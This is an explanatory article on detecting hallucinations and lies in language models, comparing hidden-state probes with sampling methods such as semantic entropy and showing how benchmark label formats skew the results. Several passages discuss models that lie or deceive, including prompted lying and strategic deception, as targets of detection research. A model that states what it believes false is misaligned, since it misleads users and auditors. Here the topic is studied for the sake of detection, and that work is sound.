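# How a benchmark's label format decides which detection method appears to work

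## Two families of detector and how a benchmark scores them

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and some of that text is false. A detector scores a model's answer for how likely it is to be false, invented or a lie. A company might use these scores to withhold unreliable answers from users. Safety researchers hope to use them in audits, where they cannot assume that a model's statements about itself are true.

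*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) sorts detectors into two families. Representation-based detectors train a small classifier on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Sampling detectors draw several answers to the same prompt and treat disagreement among them as a warning. To compare the two, researchers run both on a benchmark, a collection of answers with labels such as true and false. A benchmark's label format is defined by who or what wrote each answer, how the answer was labeled, and how positives were matched with negatives. Detectors differ in which of the benchmark's materials they take as input, so a change of format can help one detector and deprive another of input it needs.

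### Hallucinations, errors and lies

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use the term for confident, plausible falsehoods. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

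*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) calls this kind of error a confabulation, meaning a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, because an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes it. It distinguishes confabulations from misconceptions that a model learned in training and repeats every time, from systematic failures of reasoning, and from lies in pursuit of a reward. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, however, uses "confabulation" for the consistent errors and "semantic illusion" for those that change with the prompt. A detector that looks for disagreement can only find errors that vary.

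Lying depends on what the speaker believes. Under the traditional definition, given in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has therefore not lied. A true statement can also be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there.

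Research on language models usually uses a simpler definition. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that a model makes while believing it false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Under this definition, Sartre's prisoner doesn't lie, because his statement turns out to be true. In the paper's example, a model has been fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might have learned the reply as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting anything false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sets a narrower target, strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. This excludes mistakes, hallucinations,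 and known falsehoods told without deceptive intent.

Labeling an answer false takes different evidence from labeling it a lie. To label an answer false, a marker compares it with the facts, or with a reference answer that stands in for them. To label it a lie, the marker also needs to know what the model believes, which no answer key records. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are correct, and honesty, which is whether its statements match those beliefs. They complain that many benchmarks presented as tests of honesty measure accuracy.

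### A linear probe, step by step

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token while processing text. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of them produces 4,096 numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label such as true or false from these vectors. Aiersilan builds linear probes like this:

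1. Join a question and an answer into one text and run the model over it once.
2. Keep the hidden state at the last token of the answer, from every layer.
3. Repeat for up to 400 labelled answers per dataset, and divide them into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.
4. For each layer, fit a logistic regression, which means finding a weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant, so that the output comes as close as possible to the labels in the training part.
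5. Apply the fitted weights to the test answers and read off a score for each.

The formula in the last two steps is p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w·h + b, h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, false answers carry the label 1, and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. An answer with hidden state (1.2, 0.4) has z = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. An answer with hidden state (0.1, 0.9) has z = −1.2 and a score of 0.23, so the first answer is much more likely to be false according to the probe.

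Probes vary around this pattern. One of the best known, SAPLMA, is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it is not linear. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), its inventors, Azaria and Mitchell, trained it on statements from five topics and tested it on a sixth to check that it had not merely learned the topics. Other probes use almost no labelled statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that starts from the single question "Are you being deceptive?" and the replies "Yes" and "No". Subtracting the hidden state for one reply from that for the other gives a direction, and the detector measures how far each token of a response lies along it. Its inventors chose the reverse of the intuitive direction because it worked in their experiments, and finding that out presumably took some labelled examples.

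### Semantic entropy, step by step

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If it is applied directly to a model's answers, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" count as three different outcomes, even though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is the entropy computed after grouping sampled answers by meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers to a question at a temperature (the model's randomness setting) of 1. A second language model then groups answers that entail each other in the context of the question. If the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. Finally, it computes the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all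 groups.

When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete variant sets p to the share of samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate confabulation with the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which is about a cancer drug. Suppose six of ten samples name the correct protein variant, three name a second variant and one names a third. With natural logarithms, H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. H would be 0 if all ten samples shared one meaning, and 2.30, the maximum, if each had a different meaning. The method needs no labelled examples, but it also gives 0 to a wrong answer that the model repeats ten times.

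The entropy depends heavily on how answers are grouped by meaning. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as two meanings, so the entropy was high even though neither answer was wrong.

### Detectors that straddle the two families

EigenScore belongs to both families. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers, as a sampling detector would, but compares their hidden states instead of their wording. It takes one vector per answer, from the last token at the middle layer, and computes the covariance matrix Σ of the ten vectors, a ten-by-ten table of how they vary together. The score is (1/K) log det(Σ + αI), where K is the number of answers, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant, 0.001, that keeps the determinant from being zero. This equals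 the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, which measure spread in independent directions. If all ten vectors are identical, nine of the eigenvalues are zero before the constant is added, each contributes ln 0.001 = −6.9, and the score is very low. The score rises as the hidden states become more scattered. Implementations of EigenScore differ. Aiersilan, for example, uses the final layer and a higher temperature.

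Token log-probability averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token of an answer. It uses neither repeated samples nor hidden states. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the result is (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.34. A higher number means the model was less confident.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use self-assessment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show a model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and record the probability that the model gives to (A), which they call P(True). In a second version, the prompt also lists five of the model's own sampled answers, so this version requires sampling. A third adds as many as twenty solved examples, which require some labelled data. They note that a model has no explicit way of telling its own earlier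 words from words supplied by a third party.

Lie detection research also uses other types of detector. Cooney and colleagues test one in which a second language model reads the reasoning the first model writes before its answer. They also test one, based on the work of Pacchiardi and colleagues, that asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trains a classifier on the probabilities of its replies.

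Researchers classify these methods in incompatible ways. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 16 detectors, groups them by the access they need. Black-box detectors need only text, gray-box detectors need token probabilities, and white-box detectors need hidden states or other internals. It classifies semantic entropy as gray-box, while *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) classifies it as black-box and uses "white-box" for methods that need token probabilities. *OpenHalDet* classifies EigenScore as white-box, while Aiersilan calls it a hybrid but uses it as the main sampling method in the comparison. A claim that "white-box" or "sampling" detectors did well on some benchmark therefore means little without a list of the detectors tested.

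### AUROC and balanced accuracy

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive item (here, a false answer) above a random negative one (a true answer), with ties counting half. For example, a benchmark might have two false answers that score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones that score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The false answer at 0.9 scores above all three true ones, which gives 3 points. The one at 0.4 scores below 0.6, ties with 0.4 and scores above 0.1, which gives 1.5 points. There are six pairs of a false answer with a true one, so the AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a detector that scores every false answer above every true one gets 1.

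AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. This makes it suitable for comparing methods whose scores have different units. But even a high AUROC does not indicate the score at which an operator should raise an alarm.

Balanced accuracy applies once someone has chosen that cut-off. It is the mean of the true positive rate (the share of positives the detector flags) and the true negative rate (the share of negatives it doesn't flag). For example, if a detector flags one of two lies and one of eight honest statements, its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.69. A useless detector that never flags anything gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. Plain accuracy would not distinguish the two detectors, because both are right about eight of the ten statements.

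Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. In the five-answer example, the same detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.58 when it flags scores above 0.5 and 0.67 when it flags scores above 0.3.

### What a benchmark has to decide

Before anyone can compute either number, the people who build the benchmark have to settle five matters.

1. Whose answer the detector judges. Aiersilan uses supplied answers, which come with the benchmark, and gives each question a true and a false one (a paired-label protocol). Li and colleagues have the tested model write its own answer and mark it afterwards (a generate-then-judge protocol).
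2. Who or what marks the answer. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeds a fixed level. Li and colleagues use an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which can also mark an answer as an abstention, and they drop abstentions from the scoring.
3. How positives and negatives match. They may share a question and come in equal numbers, or they may fall wherever the model happened to succeed or fail, in which case the false answers may also be the answers to the harder questions. For prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues run each question once under a system prompt that encourages honesty and once under one that encourages lying.
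4. What labelled data the detector may use beforehand. A probe needs some, and the examples may come from the benchmark itself or from somewhere else.
5. How to set the threshold, if the metric needs one, and on which data.

The first and fourth decisions affect some detectors more than others, because detectors do not all take the same inputs. The table shows the inputs to the usual form of each type when the benchmark supplies the answer. It includes SelfCheckGPT, a sampling detector that checks whether fresh samples support or contradict a given answer.

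| Detector | Prompt | Supplied answer | Extra samples | Hidden states | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | yes | yes | no | yes, from the answer | yes |
| Semantic entropy | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| EigenScore | yes | no | yes | yes, from the samples | no |
| SelfCheckGPT | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Token log-probability | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Self-assessment, P(True) | yes | yes | optional | no | optional, as solved examples |
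| Follow-up questions | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Semantic entropy and EigenScore compute their scores from the prompt and the model's own samples, so replacing the supplied answer with another doesn't change the score, apart from sampling variation. Semantic entropy can also include the text being judged, however. When Farquhar and colleagues checked single claims in biographies written by GPT-4, they turned each claim into questions, sampled three new answers to each question, and added the original claim to the set before grouping by meaning.

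## True and false answers supplied in pairs

Aiersilan compared probes with sampling detectors in the paired-label format, in which each question is supplied with one true and one false answer. The probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000 AUROC, and no sampling detector scored above 0.541. The format alone is enough to explain the low scores, because any detector that takes only the question as input would score near 0.5, however good it was.

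### Where the format comes from

Two earlier methods made it common to give a model ready-made true and false text and read its hidden states. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which requires pairs. The method completes each yes-or-no question with both "Yes" and "No" and records a hidden state for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", so that the word itself no longer separates the two groups.

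Finally, the method fits a linear probe without truth labels. The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true, and training minimises (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is small when the two probabilities sum to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, which favour neither answer, give 0.25. The method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over ten datasets, against 67.2 percent for taking the answer from the model's output probabilities. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge.

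Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained SAPLMA on sentences labelled true or false. For five topics, they built the sentences from tables of facts. They used the row for hydrogen to write the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then took a value from another random row to write the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For a sixth topic, general science, ChatGPT wrote facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. The full dataset had 6,084 sentences. When tested on topics left out of its training, SAPLMA classified 71 percent of sentences correctly using the best layer of OPT-6.7b and 83 percent using the best layer of Llama 2 7B.

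As a text-only control, Azaria and Mitchell also trained the same kind of classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and it was 54 percent accurate. The wording of the sentences was therefore a poor predictor of the labels, at least across topics.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* reproduced these results closely but criticized the test sentences. Random substitution produces falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would be unlikely to write on its own. The dataset also ignores whether the model ever learned the fact. A probe could do well on such sentences and still miss the plausible errors that models make themselves.

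### Aiersilan's comparison

Aiersilan tested three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with their weights compressed to four bits each so that everything ran on one 8 GB graphics card. There were four datasets of up to 400 items:

- TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each correct answer got one randomly chosen incorrect answer as its partner.
- HaluEval-QA has questions with a background passage. Each comes with a correct answer and an invented one written by a language model.
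- FEVER has claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes.
- A synthetic set covers capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planetary orbits. The true and false answers differ in a single term.

The probes received the supplied answer, while the sampling detectors received only the question. The sampling detectors included EigenScore and self-consistency. Self-consistency drew five new answers and measured their agreement by exact match or by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning.

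Another detector, attention entropy, measured how evenly the model spread its attention over the preceding text when it processed the last token of the supplied answer. It needs no training or extra samples. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models.

| Dataset | Linear probe | EigenScore | Self-consistency, exact match | Self-consistency, embeddings | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
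| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.500–0.502 | 0.478–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.467–0.505 | 0.465–0.522 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.500–0.502 | 0.425–0.468 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Synthetic | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.639–0.774 |

Access to hidden states cannot explain this gap, because EigenScore also uses them and performed at chance. Attention entropy did well on HaluEval-QA without labels, and unlike EigenScore, it uses the supplied answer. But its best results there came from the first layer, which is close to the raw text, so it may have been responding to the answers' length or wording.

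The choice of threshold does not explain the gap either. Aiersilan computed plain accuracy using a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the probes and the best threshold for each sampling detector's scores. Despite this advantage, the sampling detectors reached at most 0.560, while every probe scored at least 0.800.

### Why a score based on the question alone gets 0.5

Take n questions, each of which appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. Suppose a detector's score depends only on the question. Question i then has the same score, sᵢ, in both of its appearances. AUROC compares every false answer with every true answer, which makes n² comparisons of two kinds:

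- In n of them, both answers belong to the same question. The scores tie, and each tie counts half, which gives n/2 points.
- The other n² − n comparisons come in twos. The false answer to question i meets the true answer to question j, and the false answer to j meets the true answer to i. One compares sᵢ with sⱼ and the other compares sⱼ with sᵢ. Either one is a win and the other a loss, or both are ties, so together they always give 1 point. That makes (n² − n)/2 points.

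The total is n²/2 points out of n², so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A sampling detector may draw fresh answers each time a question appears, so the two scores for one question differ slightly. Both scores still come from the same probability distribution, so the expected AUROC remains 0.5 and sampling only scatters the results around it. With 200 true and 200 false answers, the standard error is about 0.03 when sampling noise dominates, so roughly 95 percent of results should fall between 0.44 and 0.56. The standard error is smaller when some questions consistently score higher than others. Of the 36 sampling results that Aiersilan reports, 33 fall between 0.44 and 0.56.

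Aiersilan explains the low scores by saying that the diversity of a model's samples is "only weakly correlated" with the truth of the supplied answer. With complete pairs, the expected correlation is zero, so improving the detector would not help. Even an oracle that knew which questions the model gets wrong would score 0.5, because each of those questions appears once with a true answer and once with a false one.

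Some probes have the same limitation. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read a hidden state after the model has processed an answer from probes that read one before the model has generated anything. The second kind has access only to the question, so it could do no better than semantic entropy on a paired benchmark. The important distinction in this format is whether a detector receives the answer, which the usual division into internal and output-based detectors does not capture.

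Researchers sometimes use pairs to force a score to chance. In its original form, FEVER tests whether a system can check a claim against evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that a classifier that saw only the claims got 61.7 percent right, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same one of the three labels. One reason was that 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in refuted ones. They wrote new claims and evidence so that each claim appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with evidence that refuted it, which left a claim-only classifier guessing. One leading system that used the evidence fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent, which suggests that it had also relied on cues in the claims.

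Pairing true and false answers in a hallucination benchmark also prevents a probe from scoring well by recognising hard questions, because hard and easy questions have equal numbers of true and false answers. The format is therefore a reasonable control when every detector receives the answer, but a poor way to rank probes against detectors that receive only the question.

### Whether FEVER meets the condition

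The proof assumes that each question appears with both labels, but a refuted claim in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) may not have a supported counterpart. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or by swapping one person or place for another. Other annotators labelled each claim separately.

Aiersilan writes that every dataset pairs a true and a false answer to the same prompt, but describes FEVER as individually labelled claims and does not specify what text served as the prompt. If the prompt was a fixed instruction and the claim served as the answer, all items shared one prompt, so their scores could differ only through sampling noise and the expected AUROC is again 0.5.

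If the prompt contained the claim, the sampling detectors had information about what they were judging. The proof would not apply, and their poor results on FEVER would be a real finding, though a narrow one, because asking a model to continue a finished claim is an odd way to measure its uncertainty about that claim. The embedding version of self-consistency scored below 0.5 for all three models, which hints that the prompt did contain the claim. But the three models worked on the same claims, so their results are not independent, and only one score, 0.425, is far from chance.

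At least one dataset is also slightly unbalanced: the share of true answers ranges from 0.500 to 0.513, whereas complete pairs would give exactly 0.500. FEVER could account for this. A few missing answers would matter little, because as long as chance decides which answer in a pair is missing, the question still carries no information about the label and the expected AUROC stays at 0.5.

### Comparing the samples with the supplied answer

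Sampling detectors can use the supplied answer. Aiersilan's synthetic set includes the prompt "The capital of France is", once with "Paris" and once with "Berlin". Suppose a model answers ten times and says Paris nine times and Lyon once. The semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 for both items, so it cannot separate them. The share of samples that agree with the supplied answer can, since it is 0.9 for Paris and 0 for Berlin.

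This works only if the model tends to give the right answer. Suppose the same model is asked for the capital of Australia and says Sydney six times and Canberra four times. For each of the four items, the table gives the entropy and the share of samples that disagree with the supplied answer.

| Question | Supplied answer | Label | Semantic entropy | Share that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | true | 0.33 | 0.1 |
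| France | Berlin | false | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Australia | Canberra | true | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Australia | Sydney | false | 0.67 | 0.4 |

Entropy gets an AUROC of 0.5, as the proof requires. Disagreement gets three of the four comparisons right, for an AUROC of 0.75. It gets Sydney versus Canberra wrong because the model gives Sydney, the wrong answer, more often than Canberra.

This distinction is older than the comparison. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) separates a model's uncertainty about an input from its confidence in one particular answer. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, criticise semantic entropy for being "prompt-wise", since it gives every answer to a prompt the same score. Their alternative, semantic density, scores one answer at a time:

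1. Sample several different reference answers to the prompt.
2. Compare each one with the answer under judgement. The comparison gives 1 if the two mean the same, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they contradict each other, with values in between for partial matches.
3. Average these values, weighting each reference answer by the probability that the model assigns to it.

If the model gives Paris nine times the probability of Lyon, and these are the only reference answers, the semantic density is 0.9 for Paris and 0 for Berlin. Qiu and Miikkulainen compared semantic density with six other methods on seven models and four question-answering benchmarks, and it did best overall.

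SelfCheckGPT, which Aiersilan cites as one basis for self-consistency, compares a given answer with sampled responses. The self-consistency method in the experiment measures only how much the samples agree with each other. Comparing those samples with the supplied answer would not have required the tested model to generate anything more. Without that test, the study cannot show how probes and sampling detectors compare when both receive the answer.

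### How much the probe results show

Probes have a second advantage in this comparison because they train on labelled answers from the same benchmark. A larger study in the paired format, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), helps to separate the two advantages. It used three base models (models without chat training) and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 items. A linear probe averaged 0.952 AUROC.

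Several detectors that use the supplied answer but do not train on labels did far worse than the probes. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, averaged 0.533. Contrast-consistent search averaged 0.537 and P(True) 0.660, although P(True) reached 0.812 on one dataset. So receiving the answer is necessary in this format but not enough for a detector to do well. Much of the probes' lead seems to come from training on labels.

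Lee and colleagues also report 0.565 for INSIDE, the method that computes EigenScore, but this probably isn't a second confirmation of the proof. They ran all methods on hidden states already extracted from the benchmark's texts, whereas the original method scores newly sampled answers. On their largest dataset, which has 20,000 items, the figure was 0.594. Sampling noise could not push a question-only score that far from 0.5 with so many items, so their version must have used information beyond the question.

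The first weakness of Aiersilan's own probe results is the small test set. It is a fifth of 400 items, and with only 80 items an AUROC of 0.914 has a standard error of about 0.03. The models' AUROCs on TruthfulQA range from 0.904 to 0.915, so the differences between them are too small to be meaningful. The sampling detectors seem to have been tested on more items, since their accuracies are all consistent with 400 items, while the probes' accuracies are consistent with 80 items in three runs. Neither problem casts doubt on the main gap, which is at least 0.367 for every combination of model and dataset.

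The choice of layer probably inflates the scores a little. Aiersilan reports each probe at the layer where its AUROC was highest, and the paper describes computing that AUROC only on the test items. If so, the same items were used to choose the layer and to evaluate the probe, even though a validation set was available. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. Lee and colleagues repeated their own layer selection without the test items and found a bias of at most 0.010.

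How the items were split matters more on one dataset than on the others. Aiersilan balanced the training and test sets by label but did not keep the two answers to a question in the same set. With strict pairs, this could even lower a probe's accuracy, because a probe that memorised a question's label in training would predict the same label for the other answer in the test set, which has the opposite label.

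The synthetic set contains 200 true items but draws on only 78 facts: 30 capitals, 20 chemical symbols, 20 authors and 8 planets. Facts must therefore recur, and a random split would put the same true statements in both training and test. Near-perfect scores on this set are weak evidence that the probe can judge a fact that wasn't in its training data. Azaria and Mitchell avoided this problem by testing on topics absent from training.

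Lee and colleagues also lack a text-only control, so it is hard to tell how much of a probe's score comes from the wording of the false answers. This is a concern for FEVER, given what Schuster and colleagues found about its claims, and for HaluEval-QA, where a language model wrote all the false answers. Lee and colleagues did test answer length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.511 to 0.610 on their datasets, far below the probes. This rules out length as the main explanation for the probes' scores, but not other differences in wording.

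Aiersilan trained and tested every probe on the same dataset, so the results don't show whether a probe would work on another. Lee and colleagues' results are discouraging on this point. For each dataset, they subtracted the average hidden state of true answers from that of false answers to get a direction. Scoring answers only by their position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction from the hidden states lowered the AUROC to 0.499. But the directions for different datasets were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A probe that relies on one dataset's direction would therefore detect little on another.

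Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination leave different traces in a model, but the same pattern could also arise if each benchmark had its own style of writing false answers. Their best evidence for their explanation is an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing the hidden states further along the "false" direction made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, and removing that direction made it more truthful. A direction that reflected only writing style would be less likely to have this effect, but they tested the intervention on only one model and one dataset.

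Aiersilan expects sampling detectors to recover much of their usual performance under a generate-then-judge protocol, but did not test this. The expectation is reasonable, because when a model writes its own answer, each question has one label, set by whether that answer is true. Hard questions then produce more false answers than easy ones, so a score that depends only on the question can help predict the label. Probes may do worse under this protocol. In a small test by Lee and colleagues, the direction learned from supplied answers dropped to an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model had written itself.

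## Benchmark text that gives away the label

A benchmark's true and false answers often have different writers, and their wording can differ in ways unrelated to truth. Hidden states encode wording, so a probe trained on them with labels learns whichever feature best separates the two groups, whether that is truth, length or style. The test items come from the same writers as the training items, so a difference in style still separates true from false answers and raises the probe's AUROC. A detector that never trains on labels cannot learn which style goes with falsehood, so this leakage favours probes.

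Answer length can give away the label in HaluEval. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took questions and right answers from HotpotQA, an older question-answering dataset. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question under different instructions and then picked the more plausible one. The instruction allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one. Right answers can be as short as "Conservative", so five more words can turn one into a full sentence. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) prints an example from HaluEval in which the question asks which city two skyscrapers are in, and the false answer is a full sentence that places them in Albany. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than right ones.

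### The PARALLAX comparison

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how much such cues matter. They ran 22 detectors and a text-only control on six corpora. They tested all 22 detectors only with Llama-3.3-70B. With eleven other open-weight models, which had 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, they tested a handful of detectors on two of the corpora.

They divide the corpora into two groups. In the first, which they call teacher-forced, the prompt contains the answer text, and their diagram shows a correct and a hallucinated answer side by side. This group consists of HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and Legal (questions about court cases). The second group, which they call live-generation, consists of RAGTruth and HaluBench. By their description, the model responds freely in these corpora and the label comes afterwards.

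The two detectors that matter most for the argument, SAPLMA and DRIFT, are supervised probes. The version of SAPLMA used here is a logistic regression on the last token at one layer, which is simpler than the original network. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, averages the hidden states over the response at each of four layers between 60 and 85 percent of the model's depth. For each pair of layers, it subtracts the earlier average from the later one and appends two measures of how far apart they are. It then fits a logistic regression to the resulting 49,164 numbers. A variant that concatenated the hidden states of different layers instead did about as well, so the subtraction adds little.

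The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B from the main results. INSIDE computes EigenScore. The activation variance method trains a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled completions.

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | none | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
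| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On HaluEval, the control, which doesn't use the model, did slightly better than DRIFT. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the HaluEval test with answers generated live. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.879 across the twelve models, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT. On RAGTruth, nearly every detector scored close to chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that how benchmarks are built explains much of the field's reported progress, and that supervised probes on upper layers are the only detectors that consistently hold up.

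### What the control measures

The control turns each answer into a list of word weights with TF-IDF, a standard method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. It then compares the false answer's list with the reference answer's by their cosine, which is 1 for identical wording and 0 for answers with no words in common. The printed formula is s = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer)).

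This gives one number for each pair of answers, but an AUROC needs one for each item. For example, a HaluEval question has the right answer "U.S. Highway 60" and the false answer "U.S. Highway 70". Two of the three words match, so with plain word counts the cosine is 2/3. Two simple ways of turning this into item scores both fail to give the published results:

- If both items receive the pair's score of 0.67, the AUROC on a paired corpus is exactly 0.5, for the same reason that a question-only score gets 0.5.
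- If the control compares each answer with the reference answer, the right answer gets 1 and the false one gets 0.67. The AUROC would then be close to 1 on any paired corpus, including TruthfulQA, where the published figure is 0.69. It also would not measure leakage, because a detector in use has no reference answer.

The control must therefore work in some other way, perhaps as a classifier trained on the word weights. Even that is doubtful given the results on Legal, where the control reached 0.89 while SAPLMA scored 0.48 and DRIFT 0.53. Both probes train on labels and use hidden states computed from the text, so they should have found such a strong cue. Either the control had information the probes lacked, or something went wrong in fitting them.

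Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that the control explains 81 percent of the variance in the detectors' scores on the four teacher-forced corpora. This cannot be true of the scores in their main table, because the control has only one value per corpus. It can therefore explain only differences between corpora, which account for about 5 percent of the variance among the 88 scores.

They suspect any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's. This rule can wrongly flag a detector, because two detectors can have the same AUROC while getting different items right. It can also wrongly clear one, because a detector that beats a word-count control may still depend on features of style that word counts miss. They also apply the rule unevenly, listing DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval as the best artifact-free result for that corpus even though it is within 0.02 of the control.

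However, the need for a text-only control does not depend on these numbers. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, written with the company that built HaluBench, maps HaluBench's answers by similarity of meaning, without the questions or passages. True and false answers form separate clusters only in the part taken from HaluEval. The article gives no accuracy figure, and the company had an interest in showing that its own data was cleaner. Still, the map supports the claim that HaluEval's answers give away their labels. It also helps explain why the control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, compared with about 0.50 on live-generation corpora in a diagram in *PARALLAX*.

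Near-perfect scores on HaluEval are therefore weak evidence of hallucination detection unless a text-only control scores much lower. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which also uses hidden states, reports AUROCs of about 0.985 on HaluEval, and Aiersilan reports up to 0.998.

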